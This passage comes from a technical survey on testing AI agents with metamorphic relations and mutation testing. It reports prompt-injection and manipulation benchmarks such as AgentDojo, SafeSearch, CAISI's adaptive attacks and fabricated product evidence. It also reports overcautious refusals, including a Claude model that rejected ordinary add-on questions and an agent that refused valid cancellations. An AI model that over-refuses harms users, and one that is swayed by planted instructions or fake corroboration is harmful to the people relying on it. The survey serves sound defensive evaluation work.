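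*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a language model choose between three verdicts: the agent correctly treated the sources as agreeing, noticed a real conflict, or missed one. None of these covers an agent that reports a conflict between sources that agree. A tester who uses this scheme should add a fourth verdict for that error, or the test could fail to catch an agent that always reports a conflict.

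Models have difficulty even noticing that sources disagree. In *WikiContradict*, an early benchmark based on contradictions in Wikipedia, all the models struggled to reflect the conflict between two passages in their answers, especially when they had to reason to notice it. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, collected 1,814 questions with an average of almost ten web passages each, and found explicit contradictions in 57.2% of them. Their tests check whether a model can group the passages by answer, report all the answers, and give the reasons for each. This is better than checking for a single correct answer, but a model can pass these tests and still give a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one.

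Splitting the work between several agents can hide a conflict. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) reports that, under one policy, the system detected 34.2% of conflicts when a single agent read both claims and 10.0% when different agents read them. Without the policy, the rates were 22.5% and 18.9%, so the policy helped only when one agent read both claims. A tester checking a team of agents should therefore give the same two documents to one agent in one test and split them between agents in another.

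A tester has to know whether a conflict can be resolved before deciding whether an agent that reports it has done its job. In *CLASHarness* (2026), an agent receives competing claims from other agents, but its workspace contains the fact that decides between them. In 346 of the 600 tasks, that fact appears only in an image. Reporting the conflict without looking for that fact would be a failure. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) instead uses conflicts that are unresolvable by design.

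### The relations behind these experiments

The paired experiments translate into metamorphic relations as follows, using the rules for deriving relations from the evidence that remains:

| Experiment | Source case | Follow-up case | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DRNOISE* | True records | Add one false summary | The answer stays the same |
| *DRNOISE* | False claim in a trade review | Same claim in a forum post | The claim gains no influence |
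| Rousseau and colleagues | Accurate documents | False documents | The agent gives no answer based on them |
| Rousseau and colleagues | Credible-looking source | Same facts on a dubious site | Same answer, or abstention |
| Zhu and colleagues | Ordinary search results | Add a misleading document | The report doesn't endorse its conclusion |
| Zhu and colleagues | Misleading document arrives early | It arrives late | Similar conclusion |
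| *From Inertia to Objectivity* | Results for an observer to judge | Same results from the agent's own search | Same decision about searching again |

An agent that ignores every new document could satisfy most of these relations, so a tester also needs cases where the new document is right. In the supplier task, the tester could add corrected arrival records showing that one of Brindle's shipments was late and that all of Orison's were on time. If Orison's certification was also current, the answer should change to Orison.

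Most of the benchmarks of real disagreements have only one set of documents per question, so they don't test a metamorphic relation as they stand. A tester can create a second set by deleting every source on one side of the disagreement. The agent should then stop reporting that its sources disagree. If it still does, it is probably relying on memory or hedging out of habit.

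## Results with manipulative content

Manipulative content either embeds instructions for the agent, as in prompt injection, or makes a product, claim or source look better than it is. Both kinds differ from an ordinary false document, such as the trade review in *DRNOISE*, because whoever writes manipulative content wants a particular outcome and can try again if the first attempt fails.

The metamorphic relation for embedded instructions is that adding one should not change which actions the agent takes. The relation doesn't cover wording, because the agent may warn the user about the instruction. For deceptive presentation, the agent's judgement should stay the same unless the new presentation adds evidence. For example, adding a trial result to a supplement's page gives evidence that the supplement works, whereas just making the page look more impressive does not.

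Both relations have exceptions. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the user has authorized the instructions on that list. AgentDyn, a benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores all of them can fail its task. The relation should therefore cover only actions that the user neither requested nor delegated.

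Deceptive presentation is harder to separate from evidence. If a seller invents three reviews that seem independent, their agreement looks like real evidence to anyone who doesn't know the seller wrote all three. An agent that believes the reviews can be exploited, but it may have reasoned sensibly from what it saw.

### AgentDojo

Many tests of embedded instructions use AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker tasks, and pairs each user task with every attacker task in the same environment. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 such pairs, 560 of them in the workspace.

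In each pair, the agent works on the user's request and finds the attacker's instruction in a tool response. The benchmark then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), the attacker's goal is unrelated to the user's task, so obeying it has a visible effect. This avoids the problem with the £500 invoice, where payment doesn't show whether the agent obeyed the line urging approval, because it should pay with or without that line.

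AgentDojo reports three scores: success at the user's task without an attack, success at the user's task during an attack, and the attacker's success. An agent can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker, so the last two can overlap. If U is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task and A the share in which it completes the attacker's, the share in which it does only the user's task lies between

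max(0, U − A) and min(U, 1 − A).

With U at 70% and A at 10%, that is anywhere from 60% to 70%, so testers should count these runs directly.

The attacker's success rate also misses some violations. An agent counts as having resisted if it starts the attacker's task but gets a detail wrong, or if it reads the attacker's instruction and abandons the user's task. In both cases the agent changed its actions, which violates the relation.

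Attacks succeed most often where the relation is hardest to apply. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of tasks in which the user specified the action.

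Current models resist embedded instructions far better than earlier ones. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. With no successes in 129 independent scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the later Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

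### SafeSearch

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of manipulation on agents that search the web. Language models wrote its 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks, which include embedded instructions, advertising and misinformation. In each case, the agent receives an ordinary question and five real search results. The manipulated version adds one unreliable page.

Dong and colleagues kept a case only if a baseline agent using the small model Qwen3-8B gave the harmful response with the page but not without it. This selection shows that each page can cause the harmful response, but it also raises the failure rates, so those rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong on the real web.

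The researchers tested 17 models and three agent designs, running each case three times. These are the shares of runs in which GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful response:

| Agent design | Embedded instructions | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, using the user's exact words | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Up to three searches, when the agent chooses | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
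| Several rounds of search and review | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

The last design stopped most of the embedded instructions but far less of the misinformation. Similarly, GPT-5 with the second design never followed an embedded instruction but was still vulnerable to other risks. Testing only whether agents followed embedded instructions would have missed most of the remaining problem.

The last design helped partly because the agent searched more. The unreliable page appeared only in the first search, so later searches could reveal that it was unreliable. With the second design and a limit of nine searches, GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful response in 74% of runs when it could stop early and in 37% when it had to use all nine. Early stopping also contributed to the failures in *DRNOISE*.

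### Invented evidence for products

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied deceptive presentation more closely. The researchers wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each question they chose a product or service for an imaginary attacker to promote. The agents searched a saved set of real Google results. In the manipulated runs, the researchers replaced one or three of the top results.

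Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean results and once with each of six manipulations, for 308 runs per model. A language model judged whether the answer recommended the attacker's product:

| Manipulation | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in hidden text | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence in hidden text | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Search summary that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
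| One source with false authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Instructions almost never worked, while invented evidence often did. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the content of the hidden text. Gemini 3 Flash was among the models with the highest figures in both rows, recommending the product for 1 of 44 questions with hidden instructions and for 8 with hidden evidence.

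Across all six manipulations, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product in 31.4% of runs, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the manipulative pages and judged the answers, which could have favoured it. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all the judgements in a sample, so biased judging is probably not the main reason for GPT-5.4-mini's low rate.

Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product more often as the number of apparently independent sources grew, from 39% of cases with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made little difference. The small models tested by Metales and colleagues, by contrast, treated copies as extra evidence. A tester should therefore add both copies and apparently independent sources, since an agent may resist one but not the other.

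A yes-or-no check can also miss influence. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the sources cited one another, 15.0% of the answers that did not recommend the product had still moved by at least 0.3 from the clean answer. With hidden text, the figure was below 3%. Because hidden text had almost no effect on average, that figure roughly indicates how often answers move this far by chance, so most of the 15.0% is probably a real effect.

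### Why resistance needs a second figure

An agent can resist all manipulation by ignoring every source. Chen and colleagues found something close to this in a smaller experiment that asked ten questions about which add-on to install for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. In the manipulated version, three sources recommended an add-on that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

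With clean search results, however, Claude gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and for eight of them it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. Claude's unhelpful refusals still satisfied the relation because its judgement didn't change.

Defences can have the same side effect. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard, a filter that removes suspected instructions, blocked every standard attack but also removed harmless content that agents needed, which reduced success on tasks without an attack by a quarter to a half. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack under its default prompt, but it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details. The researchers had to instruct it not to ask for clarification before they could tell whether it resisted the attacks or merely failed to act.

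The second figure has to measure whether the agent completed the task correctly, because a manipulated answer can look helpful. In SafeSearch, a language model rated how useful the answers seemed, and the tool-calling design averaged 92.2 out of 100 with the unreliable page and 91.4 without it. Asking the agent to review its own work doesn't solve this. For successful manipulations in consumer technology, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, while the separate judge used by Chen and colleagues rated them at 0.30.

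### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed perturbation operator makes the same kind of change however the agent responds, but an attacker can study failed attacks and try something else. A low violation rate on a fixed set of cases therefore estimates the agent's resistance to those cases, but gives little idea of what a determined attacker could achieve.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they are developed for a specific model. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, where the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model using some of the workspace tasks. The best one succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks they had held back. The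 new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

Ma and colleagues automated this kind of test. A language model rewrites an injection up to six times, knowing only how often each earlier version succeeded. These are the results for four defences on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
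| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts what the agent may do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard did best against the fixed attack, but DRIFT resisted the adaptive attack much better than PIGuard did. Two other defences, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker if the defences' rules are correct. However, CaMeL caused the largest drop in ordinary task success on four of the five models.

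*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap with the small model Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones.

An attacker can also repeat an attack without adapting it. When CAISI tried attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. In terms of pass^k, the agent's average rate of resisting the attacks was 43% for k = 1 and 20% for k = 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always include a success, so some of the attacks must have had very little chance of working. CAISI recommends reporting each harmful task separately, partly because sending a harmless email matters much less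 than running a malicious program.

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety, because the search for an attack may have been poor. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attacker never succeeded against most combinations of model and defence, so it had no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore claim robustness only against fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks can even be less effective than fixed ones. Ma and colleagues required each new injection to differ from the original ones, and against some weak defences the new injections were less successful.

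Large numbers of attacks don't guarantee variety. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on successful attacks from two automated tools. The tool that found 7,132 attacks produced a weaker defence than the one that found 4,282. In the worst case for each, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks after training on the larger set and 11 of 40 after training on the smaller. The difference could be due to chance, but three of the four comparisons went the same way. The researchers attribute the result partly to the tools reusing a few techniques in different words.

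### What fixed sets are still good for

Fixed test sets remain useful for detecting regressions, as Terragni suggests for metamorphic tests in general. An adaptive attacker is less suited to this because it produces different cases for each version, so a higher attack success rate might only mean that the attacker's search went better the second time.

In Dong and colleagues' fixed cases, a warning in the prompt about unreliable websites made little difference to harmful responses, while a filter roughly halved them. Giving agents fewer search results increased harmful responses, which a developer who cuts search results to save money might not expect.

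A fixed test set becomes less useful once an agent passes all of it, so testers need to add harder cases, such as attacks that have beaten a robust model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, and each model failed at least once. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, then retried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44–81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A small set drawn from the most robust model's failures can therefore reveal more than a large set of easy attacks.

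Developers should keep some manipulative test cases out of training. Zorz reports that standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained with PIPETTE, a method that rewards finding new attack techniques. Attackers who could rewrite their injections about 250 times still beat these agents on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which were chosen because simple attacks had beaten the untrained model.

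## Planting faults in the agent to test the tests

When an agent passes every test, either the agent is good or the tests are too weak to expose its faults. A tester can find out which by breaking the agent on purpose and rerunning the tests. If the tester deletes the rule about delivery notes from the invoice agent's prompt and every test still passes, the tests don't check that rule.

### What a tester can break

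Bhardwaj describes an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a language model, and the logic that controls its steps. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, add two parts that matter when several agents share the work: permissions, which determine the tools each agent may use, and delegation, which determines the other agents it may hand tasks to.

| Part | Planted fault | Real event it imitates |
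|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Delete one instruction | A careless edit |
| Tools | Remove a tool, or make it return errors | A service that changes or breaks |
| Model | Switch to an older model | An attempt to save money |
| Context | Cut off the end of every document | A full context window |
| Permissions | Let an agent use a forbidden tool | A mistaken policy change |
| Delegation | Send tasks to the wrong agent | A wiring mistake |

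Bhardwaj's AgentAssay framework has 12 mutation operators in four classes. The prompt operators replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text or delete an instruction. The tool operators remove a tool, reorder the list of tools or put misleading information in a tool's description. The model operators switch to a model of similar ability or to a weaker one. The context operators shorten the context, add irrelevant passages or reorder it.

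Several of these changes are not faults. For example, an agent should work just as well after someone reorders its tools, and one of Bhardwaj's own metamorphic relations requires this. If the agent behaves the same, the mutant is equivalent and no test can kill it. If it behaves differently, the tester has found a weakness in the original agent, which is useful but is little evidence of how good the tests are.

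The context operators produce a mutant only if they change the system rather than a single input, for example by making the harness shorten every document.

### From neural networks to agents

Researchers adapted mutation testing to neural networks before they tried it on agents. In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) planted faults in the training data or the training program, for example by mislabelling some images or removing a layer, and then retrained the network. They defined eight mutation operators of this kind and, because retraining can take hours, another eight that alter the trained network directly.

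With a large set of test images, the ordinary mutation score told them little, because almost every mutant got at least one image wrong. They therefore counted how many classes of image exposed each mutant. If M is the set of mutants and the network sorts images into k classes, the score is

(total number of classes killed, summed over all mutants) / (|M| × k).

A mutant that misreads a few sevens but no other digit contributes only one of its ten possible kills. According to the paper, the operators are not meant to imitate human mistakes.

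DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, is based on real faults that its designers collected from Stack Overflow posts, GitHub issues and expert interviews. They derived 35 mutation operators from these faults, such as setting a bad learning rate. They implemented 24 of them, according to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025). Training the same network twice can give different results, so DeepCrime trains each version several times. By default, a mutant counts as killed if the difference between its results and the original network's has a p-value below 0.05 and the effect is not negligible (*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, 2025).

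Most testers can't retrain a leading language model, so they usually create mutants of an agent by changing the text and code around the model, which takes seconds. Running the tests on each mutant takes most of the time.

### AgentAssay's definition of a kill

Bhardwaj also defines kills statistically. A set of tests kills a mutant if at least one of these things happens in at least one test scenario:

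- The verdict changes, for instance from pass to fail.
- The pass rates differ significantly and by at least a set minimum.
- The distribution of outputs, or of features such as which tools the agent used, differs significantly.

The third condition can detect changes that don't affect the pass rate, but an agent that reaches the right answer by a different method hasn't failed.

Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if repeated runs show no significant difference from the original, and acknowledges that this can inflate the mutation score. The inflation is worst if the tester looks for differences only in the scenarios under evaluation, because every mutant that the tests miss is then excluded from the calculation and even poor tests get a perfect score.

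The paper also offers a theorem. If a set of tests has mutation score τ, the probability that it detects a real regression of size δ is at least

τ(1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)),

where δ₀ depends on how much a single mutation typically changes the agent's behaviour. But the proof assumes the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones. Bhardwaj says that nobody has validated this for agents at scale, so the theorem is not evidence that a high score means good tests.

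The experiments don't supply that evidence either. They included 750 runs configured for mutation analysis, with five models and three scenarios, but the paper reports no mutation scores. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation. Comparing patterns of behaviour reportedly detected changes in 86% of checks, while the agents' pass rate stayed at 100%. The paper doesn't describe any planted fault that caused these changes, so they may have been harmless variation.

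### Five mutants of the invoice agent

Suppose a tester has four tests for the invoice agent. Two are metamorphic relations: the payment should stay the same when the documents change order, and it should fall by a fifth after a correction from 100 delivered units to 80. The other two have known answers. The agent should pay £500 on the original invoice, and it should withhold payment and ask for proof when both delivery notes are missing. The original agent passes all four, and the tester makes five mutants:

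| Mutant | New order | Correction | Original invoice | Notes missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt no longer says to pay only for delivered goods | – | Killed | – | Killed |
| Tool that opens delivery notes always fails | – | – | Killed | – |
| Prompt no longer says to ask for missing documents | – | – | – | Killed |
| Agent may now change suppliers' bank details | – | – | – | – |
| Harness no longer blocks a refund tool that nobody has connected | – | – | – | – |

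The first mutant pays £500 whatever the delivery notes say. The second never pays, which only the original invoice reveals, as before. The third withholds payment but doesn't tell anyone why. The relation about document order kills none of the three, because each mutant makes the same mistake in both runs.

The last mutant removes the rule that blocks the refund tool. It is equivalent to the original agent because the rule never reaches the model and there is no refund tool to call. The tests kill three of the four killable mutants, for a mutation score of 3/4.

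Mistakes about the other two mutants change the score. If the tester wrongly counts the equivalent mutant as killable, the score is 3/5. If the tester also mistakes a random difference for a kill of that mutant, it is 4/5. If the tester instead assumes that the bank-details mutant is equivalent because no test has detected it, the score is 3/3.

The bank-details mutant is the most useful of the five because it reveals a missing test. The tester could add a test in which an email asks the agent to send the supplier's payments to a new account. The mutant might make this change, which the original agent can't make.

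### Ten workflows and 1,084 mutants

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the largest of these experiments on agents. They used ten workflows, containing 49 agents and 47 tools in total, written for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. In one workflow, an airline's triage agent passes customers to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. The question-answering agent may look up answers but not change seats. A mutant might remove the handoff to the question-answering agent or allow that agent to change seats.

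The 14 operators produced 1,873 mutants. The researchers limited the number per operator and workflow, which left 1,084, and used the small model gpt-4.1-mini for a total of 29,601 runs. Three criteria determined whether a test killed a mutant:

- **Structure.** The agents call different tools, attempt different forbidden calls or make different handoffs.
- **Outcome.** The workflow refuses a task it used to complete, or the reverse, or its sequence of steps changes.
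- **Safety.** An agent successfully calls a tool that the original workflow forbids it to use.

Each test is a prompt aimed at one part of the workflow, such as a particular handoff. The full set has 403 tests, and 248 of them try to make an agent use a forbidden tool. The researchers selected three smaller sets from it to represent common practice. The developer-style set concentrates on agents within two handoffs of the start. The end-to-end set has at most two tests per agent, and the random set is a 10% sample. These are the mutation scores:

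| Tests | Structure | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-style | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| End-to-end | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Full set | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Killable mutants* | *983* | *1,010* | *177* |

The scores for individual operators vary much more. This is how the three smaller sets did on the outcome criterion:

| Planted fault | Developer-style | End-to-end | Random |
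|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a handoff | 77% | 56% | 56% |
| Redirect a handoff | 68% | 47% | 39% |
| Reverse a handoff | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| Add a handoff | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| Take a tool away from an agent | 100% | 85% | 71% |
| Give an agent a different tool instead | 96% | 65% | 68% |
| Make a tool fail | 73% | 26% | 11% |
| Rename a tool | 100% | 96% | 87% |
| Allow a forbidden tool | 62% | 57% | 49% |
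| Forbid an allowed tool | 97% | 65% | 62% |
| Delete a restriction | 28% | 20% | 19% |
| Remove an agent | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Swap two agents' instructions | 63% | 60% | 44% |
| Clear an agent's instructions | 38% | 32% | 27% |

Poor detection of failing tools is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how agents cope with missing information. A test can catch a failing tool only if the agent calls it, and the random set rarely prompted the agents to do so. Permission faults show up only if an agent tries to do something it shouldn't. The end-to-end set contains no such requests, so it can catch these faults only when an agent makes a forbidden call unprompted.

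The figures for deleted restrictions are harder to interpret because the paper says in one place that the tool stays uncallable after the deletion and in another that the deletion adds a capability. None of the mutants with deleted restrictions was killable on the safety criterion, so their low scores are weak evidence that the tests missed something dangerous. The safety scores come entirely from two other operators, one that allows a forbidden tool and one that gives an agent a different tool.

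### Why the full set scores 100%

Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a mutant as killable only if at least one test in the full set kills it. The full set's score is therefore perfect by definition, and would be even if its tests were poor. The paper presents this score as a reference point for the smaller sets, not as a finding.

The definition also excludes mutants that no test detected. Of the 80 mutants with a failing tool, 62 counted as killable on the outcome criterion. The developer-style tests killed 45 of them, which is 73% of the 62 but 56% of all 80. The 18 excluded mutants may be equivalent or may contain real faults that the tests missed, and somebody would have to inspect them to find out. To save money, the researchers ran only the tests aimed at the part that each mutant changed, so a different test might have exposed some of the 18.

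The gap between the sets partly reflects their size, since the full set has about ten times as many tests as the random one. The smaller sets are also the researchers' stand-ins for tests a developer would write for a real product, so the 71.7% doesn't estimate how many faults a typical company's tests would catch. More usefully, the study found that tests of ordinary tasks tend to miss certain kinds of fault, especially failing tools and excessive permissions.

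### Kills by chance

An agent that varies from run to run can make an equivalent mutant look different from the original. The workflow study ran each relevant test three times on a mutant and counted a kill if at least two of the runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. Suppose an unchanged agent deviates from its usual behaviour in a share q of runs. The probability that a test kills it by mistake is

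3q²(1 − q) + q³.

For q = 10%, this is 2.8%, which seems low. But one kill is enough, so the risk grows with the number of tests, as it does for false alarms. These are the figures for independent tests:

| Runs in which an unchanged agent deviates | False kill by one test | At least one false kill in 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 57% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 96% |

At a deviation rate of 10%, the four invoice tests would produce a false kill in about 11% of cases. With 30 tests, the bank-details mutant would more likely than not appear to be killed, even if none of the tests involved bank details.

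In the workflow study, chance could also widen the gap between the full set and the others. If a test in the full set kills an equivalent mutant by chance, that mutant counts as killable. A smaller set without that test will probably miss the mutant and so score lower, even though the mutant has no fault to find.

The outcome criterion seems especially vulnerable, because a change in the order of steps is enough to kill a mutant. The safety criterion is much less vulnerable, because the original workflow blocks forbidden calls and an unchanged copy could never make one successfully. The finding that the developer-style tests caught only 55.9% of the safety mutants is therefore more reliable than the scores on the other two criteria.

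Testers can measure how often kills happen by chance if they include an unmodified copy of the agent among the mutants, because any kill of that copy is false. Kahani and Bagherzadeh report no such control, so nobody can tell how many of their kills were false.

Requiring all three runs to differ also reduces false kills. With this rule, an unchanged agent that deviates in 10% of runs has a 3% chance of at least one false kill across 30 tests. But this stricter rule misses more real faults. If a fault changes the agent's behaviour in 70% of runs, a test detects it 78% of the time under the two-of-three rule and 34% of the time under the stricter one.

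### When a broken tool raises the pass rate

Another way to limit false kills is to compare the pass rate over the whole set of tests. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, tried this with seven faults in an airline agent from τ²-bench. A set of tests counted as detecting a fault only if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero. The 50 hand-written tasks detected none of the faults, and 90 tasks generated by a language model detected one.

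One fault removed the tool for cancelling reservations. The original agent had passed three of the seven hand-written tasks that involved cancellation, and the mutant failed all seven. But the total number of tasks passed rose from 25 to 27, because the mutant happened to do better on unrelated tasks. In a shop version of the experiment, removing a tool made the agent fail all six of the relevant tasks that the original had passed, while the total rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

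The tester can predict this problem before planting the fault. If b of the tasks that depend on the tool pass with the original agent, and there are N tasks in all, the fault can directly lower the pass rate by at most

b/N.

For the cancellation tool this is 3/50, or 6 points, so the fault itself could not cause a drop of more than 10 points. The same was true of four of the five faults whose affected tasks Yadav could identify.

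Looking at just the affected tasks reveals the breakage only if the original agent can do them. When Yadav reran the seven cancellation tasks three times each, the mutant passed none of the 21 runs and the original passed only 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The 1,120 airline conversations in the main experiment cost only $3.17, so Yadav could have afforded more runs.

A planted change can improve the agent. Deleting a rule about cancellations within 24 hours raised the pass rate by 31 points on the 13 tasks that involved the rule, because the original agent had been applying it too strictly and refusing valid requests. A tester who looks only for a drop in the pass rate would miss this change and the problem it reveals in the original prompt.

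The generated tasks detected only one fault, which made the agent transfer every customer to a human. Scores based on the final database barely changed, since in many tasks doing nothing leaves the database in the correct state. Scores from a language-model judge that read the conversations fell by 22 points. So whether a set of tests kills a mutant depends on the checker as well as the tasks.

### Predicting kills without running the agent

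Running every test on every mutant takes a lot of compute, so a tester may instead read the tests and predict which faults they would catch. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) compared such predictions with actual runs. They planted 25 faults in the prompts of agents for banks, insurers and hospitals. One fault raised the threshold for reporting a cash transaction from $10,000 to $15,000. They then had language models write 180 sets of 30 tests each.

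A language model predicted whether each set would expose each fault, then judged whether the set had exposed it when the agent ran. The prediction and the judgment differed in about a third of cases. Predictions were especially poor for faults that make an agent easier to manipulate. For sets written by Claude Sonnet 4, the model predicted that 67% would expose such a fault, but only 20% did.

A human expert who checked 50 of the predictions disagreed with seven, and in all seven the model had wrongly predicted that a test would catch the fault. Typically, the test covered the right topic but didn't create a situation in which the faulty agent would behave differently from a correct one. For instance, a $12,000 deposit reveals the wrong threshold, but a $20,000 deposit doesn't, because both agents report it.

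Luong and Sanyal planted five faults at a time and never ran an unmodified agent, so some of the failures they observed may have been ordinary mistakes by the agent or the result of several faults together. The comparison still shows that a plausible test can fail to expose the fault it seems to target.

### Altering good outputs to test the scorer

To check a scorer without running an agent, a tester can damage an output known to be good and see whether its score falls. The damaged output stands in for the work of a faulty agent. For the invoice agent, the tester could take a good report and delete the sentence about the delivery notes disagreeing.

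Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *WorkflowPerturb*, did this with 4,973 step-by-step plans for tasks such as finding an object in a house. They removed, merged or reworded steps, each at three levels of severity, which produced 44,757 altered plans. They chose these changes from ones they had often seen while running a system at Microsoft that turns troubleshooting guides into automated workflows. The score should fall when steps are removed but not when they are reworded.

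These are the average scores from a GPT-4o judge and from BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share:

| Steps altered | Judge, removed | Judge, reworded | BLEU, removed | BLEU, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The judge correctly ignored the rewording, while BLEU penalised it heavily. But the judge gave almost the same score to plans that had lost 30% of their steps and plans that had lost half, so a developer could use the judge to detect damage but not to measure its severity.

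The researchers also recommend an alarm for missing steps, which goes off when a measure of matching steps falls below 0.75. It missed 41.6% of the plans that had lost 30% of their steps. The arithmetic explains many of the misses. The measure is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the new plan's steps that match the original, and the share of the original's steps that survive. The typical plan has six steps, and the 30% level removes two of them. All the remaining steps match and 4/6 of the original steps survive, so the score is

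2 × 1 × (4/6) / (1 + 4/6) = 0.8,

and the alarm stays silent. A higher threshold would catch these plans but would also raise more false alarms. Even at 0.75, the alarm went off for 21.5% of the plans in which half the steps had merely been reworded.

Kanda and colleagues compared written plans without executing them, so their results don't show which missing steps would make a task fail. In a real test, the tester should remove the parts that matter most, such as the warning about the delivery notes in a report on the invoice, rather than its introduction.

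### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

A mutation score is a useful measure of quality only if tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones. For ordinary software, there is good evidence that they often do. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2014 study of several Java projects in which mutation scores correlated significantly with the detection of real faults. A 2021 study at Google found that tests written to kill mutants also caught real bugs in production systems. A 2022 study confirmed the link with a larger collection of Java bugs.

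Researchers measure this link by comparing which tests catch a mutant with which tests catch a real fault. If K_m is the set of tests that kill the mutant and K_f the set that detect the fault, two simple measures are

|K_m ∩ K_f| / |K_m| and |K_m ∩ K_f| / |K_m ∪ K_f|.

The first measure is the share of the tests that kill the mutant that also detect the fault. The second measures how similar the two sets of tests are, by dividing the number of tests in both sets by the number in either. Suppose tests 1 to 4 kill a mutant and tests 3 to 10 detect a real fault. Two of the four tests that kill the mutant also detect the fault, so the first measure is 50%. The two sets contain ten different tests between them, so the second is 2/10, or 20%. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) judges a whole set of mutants by a related figure, the share of them that couple with real bugs.

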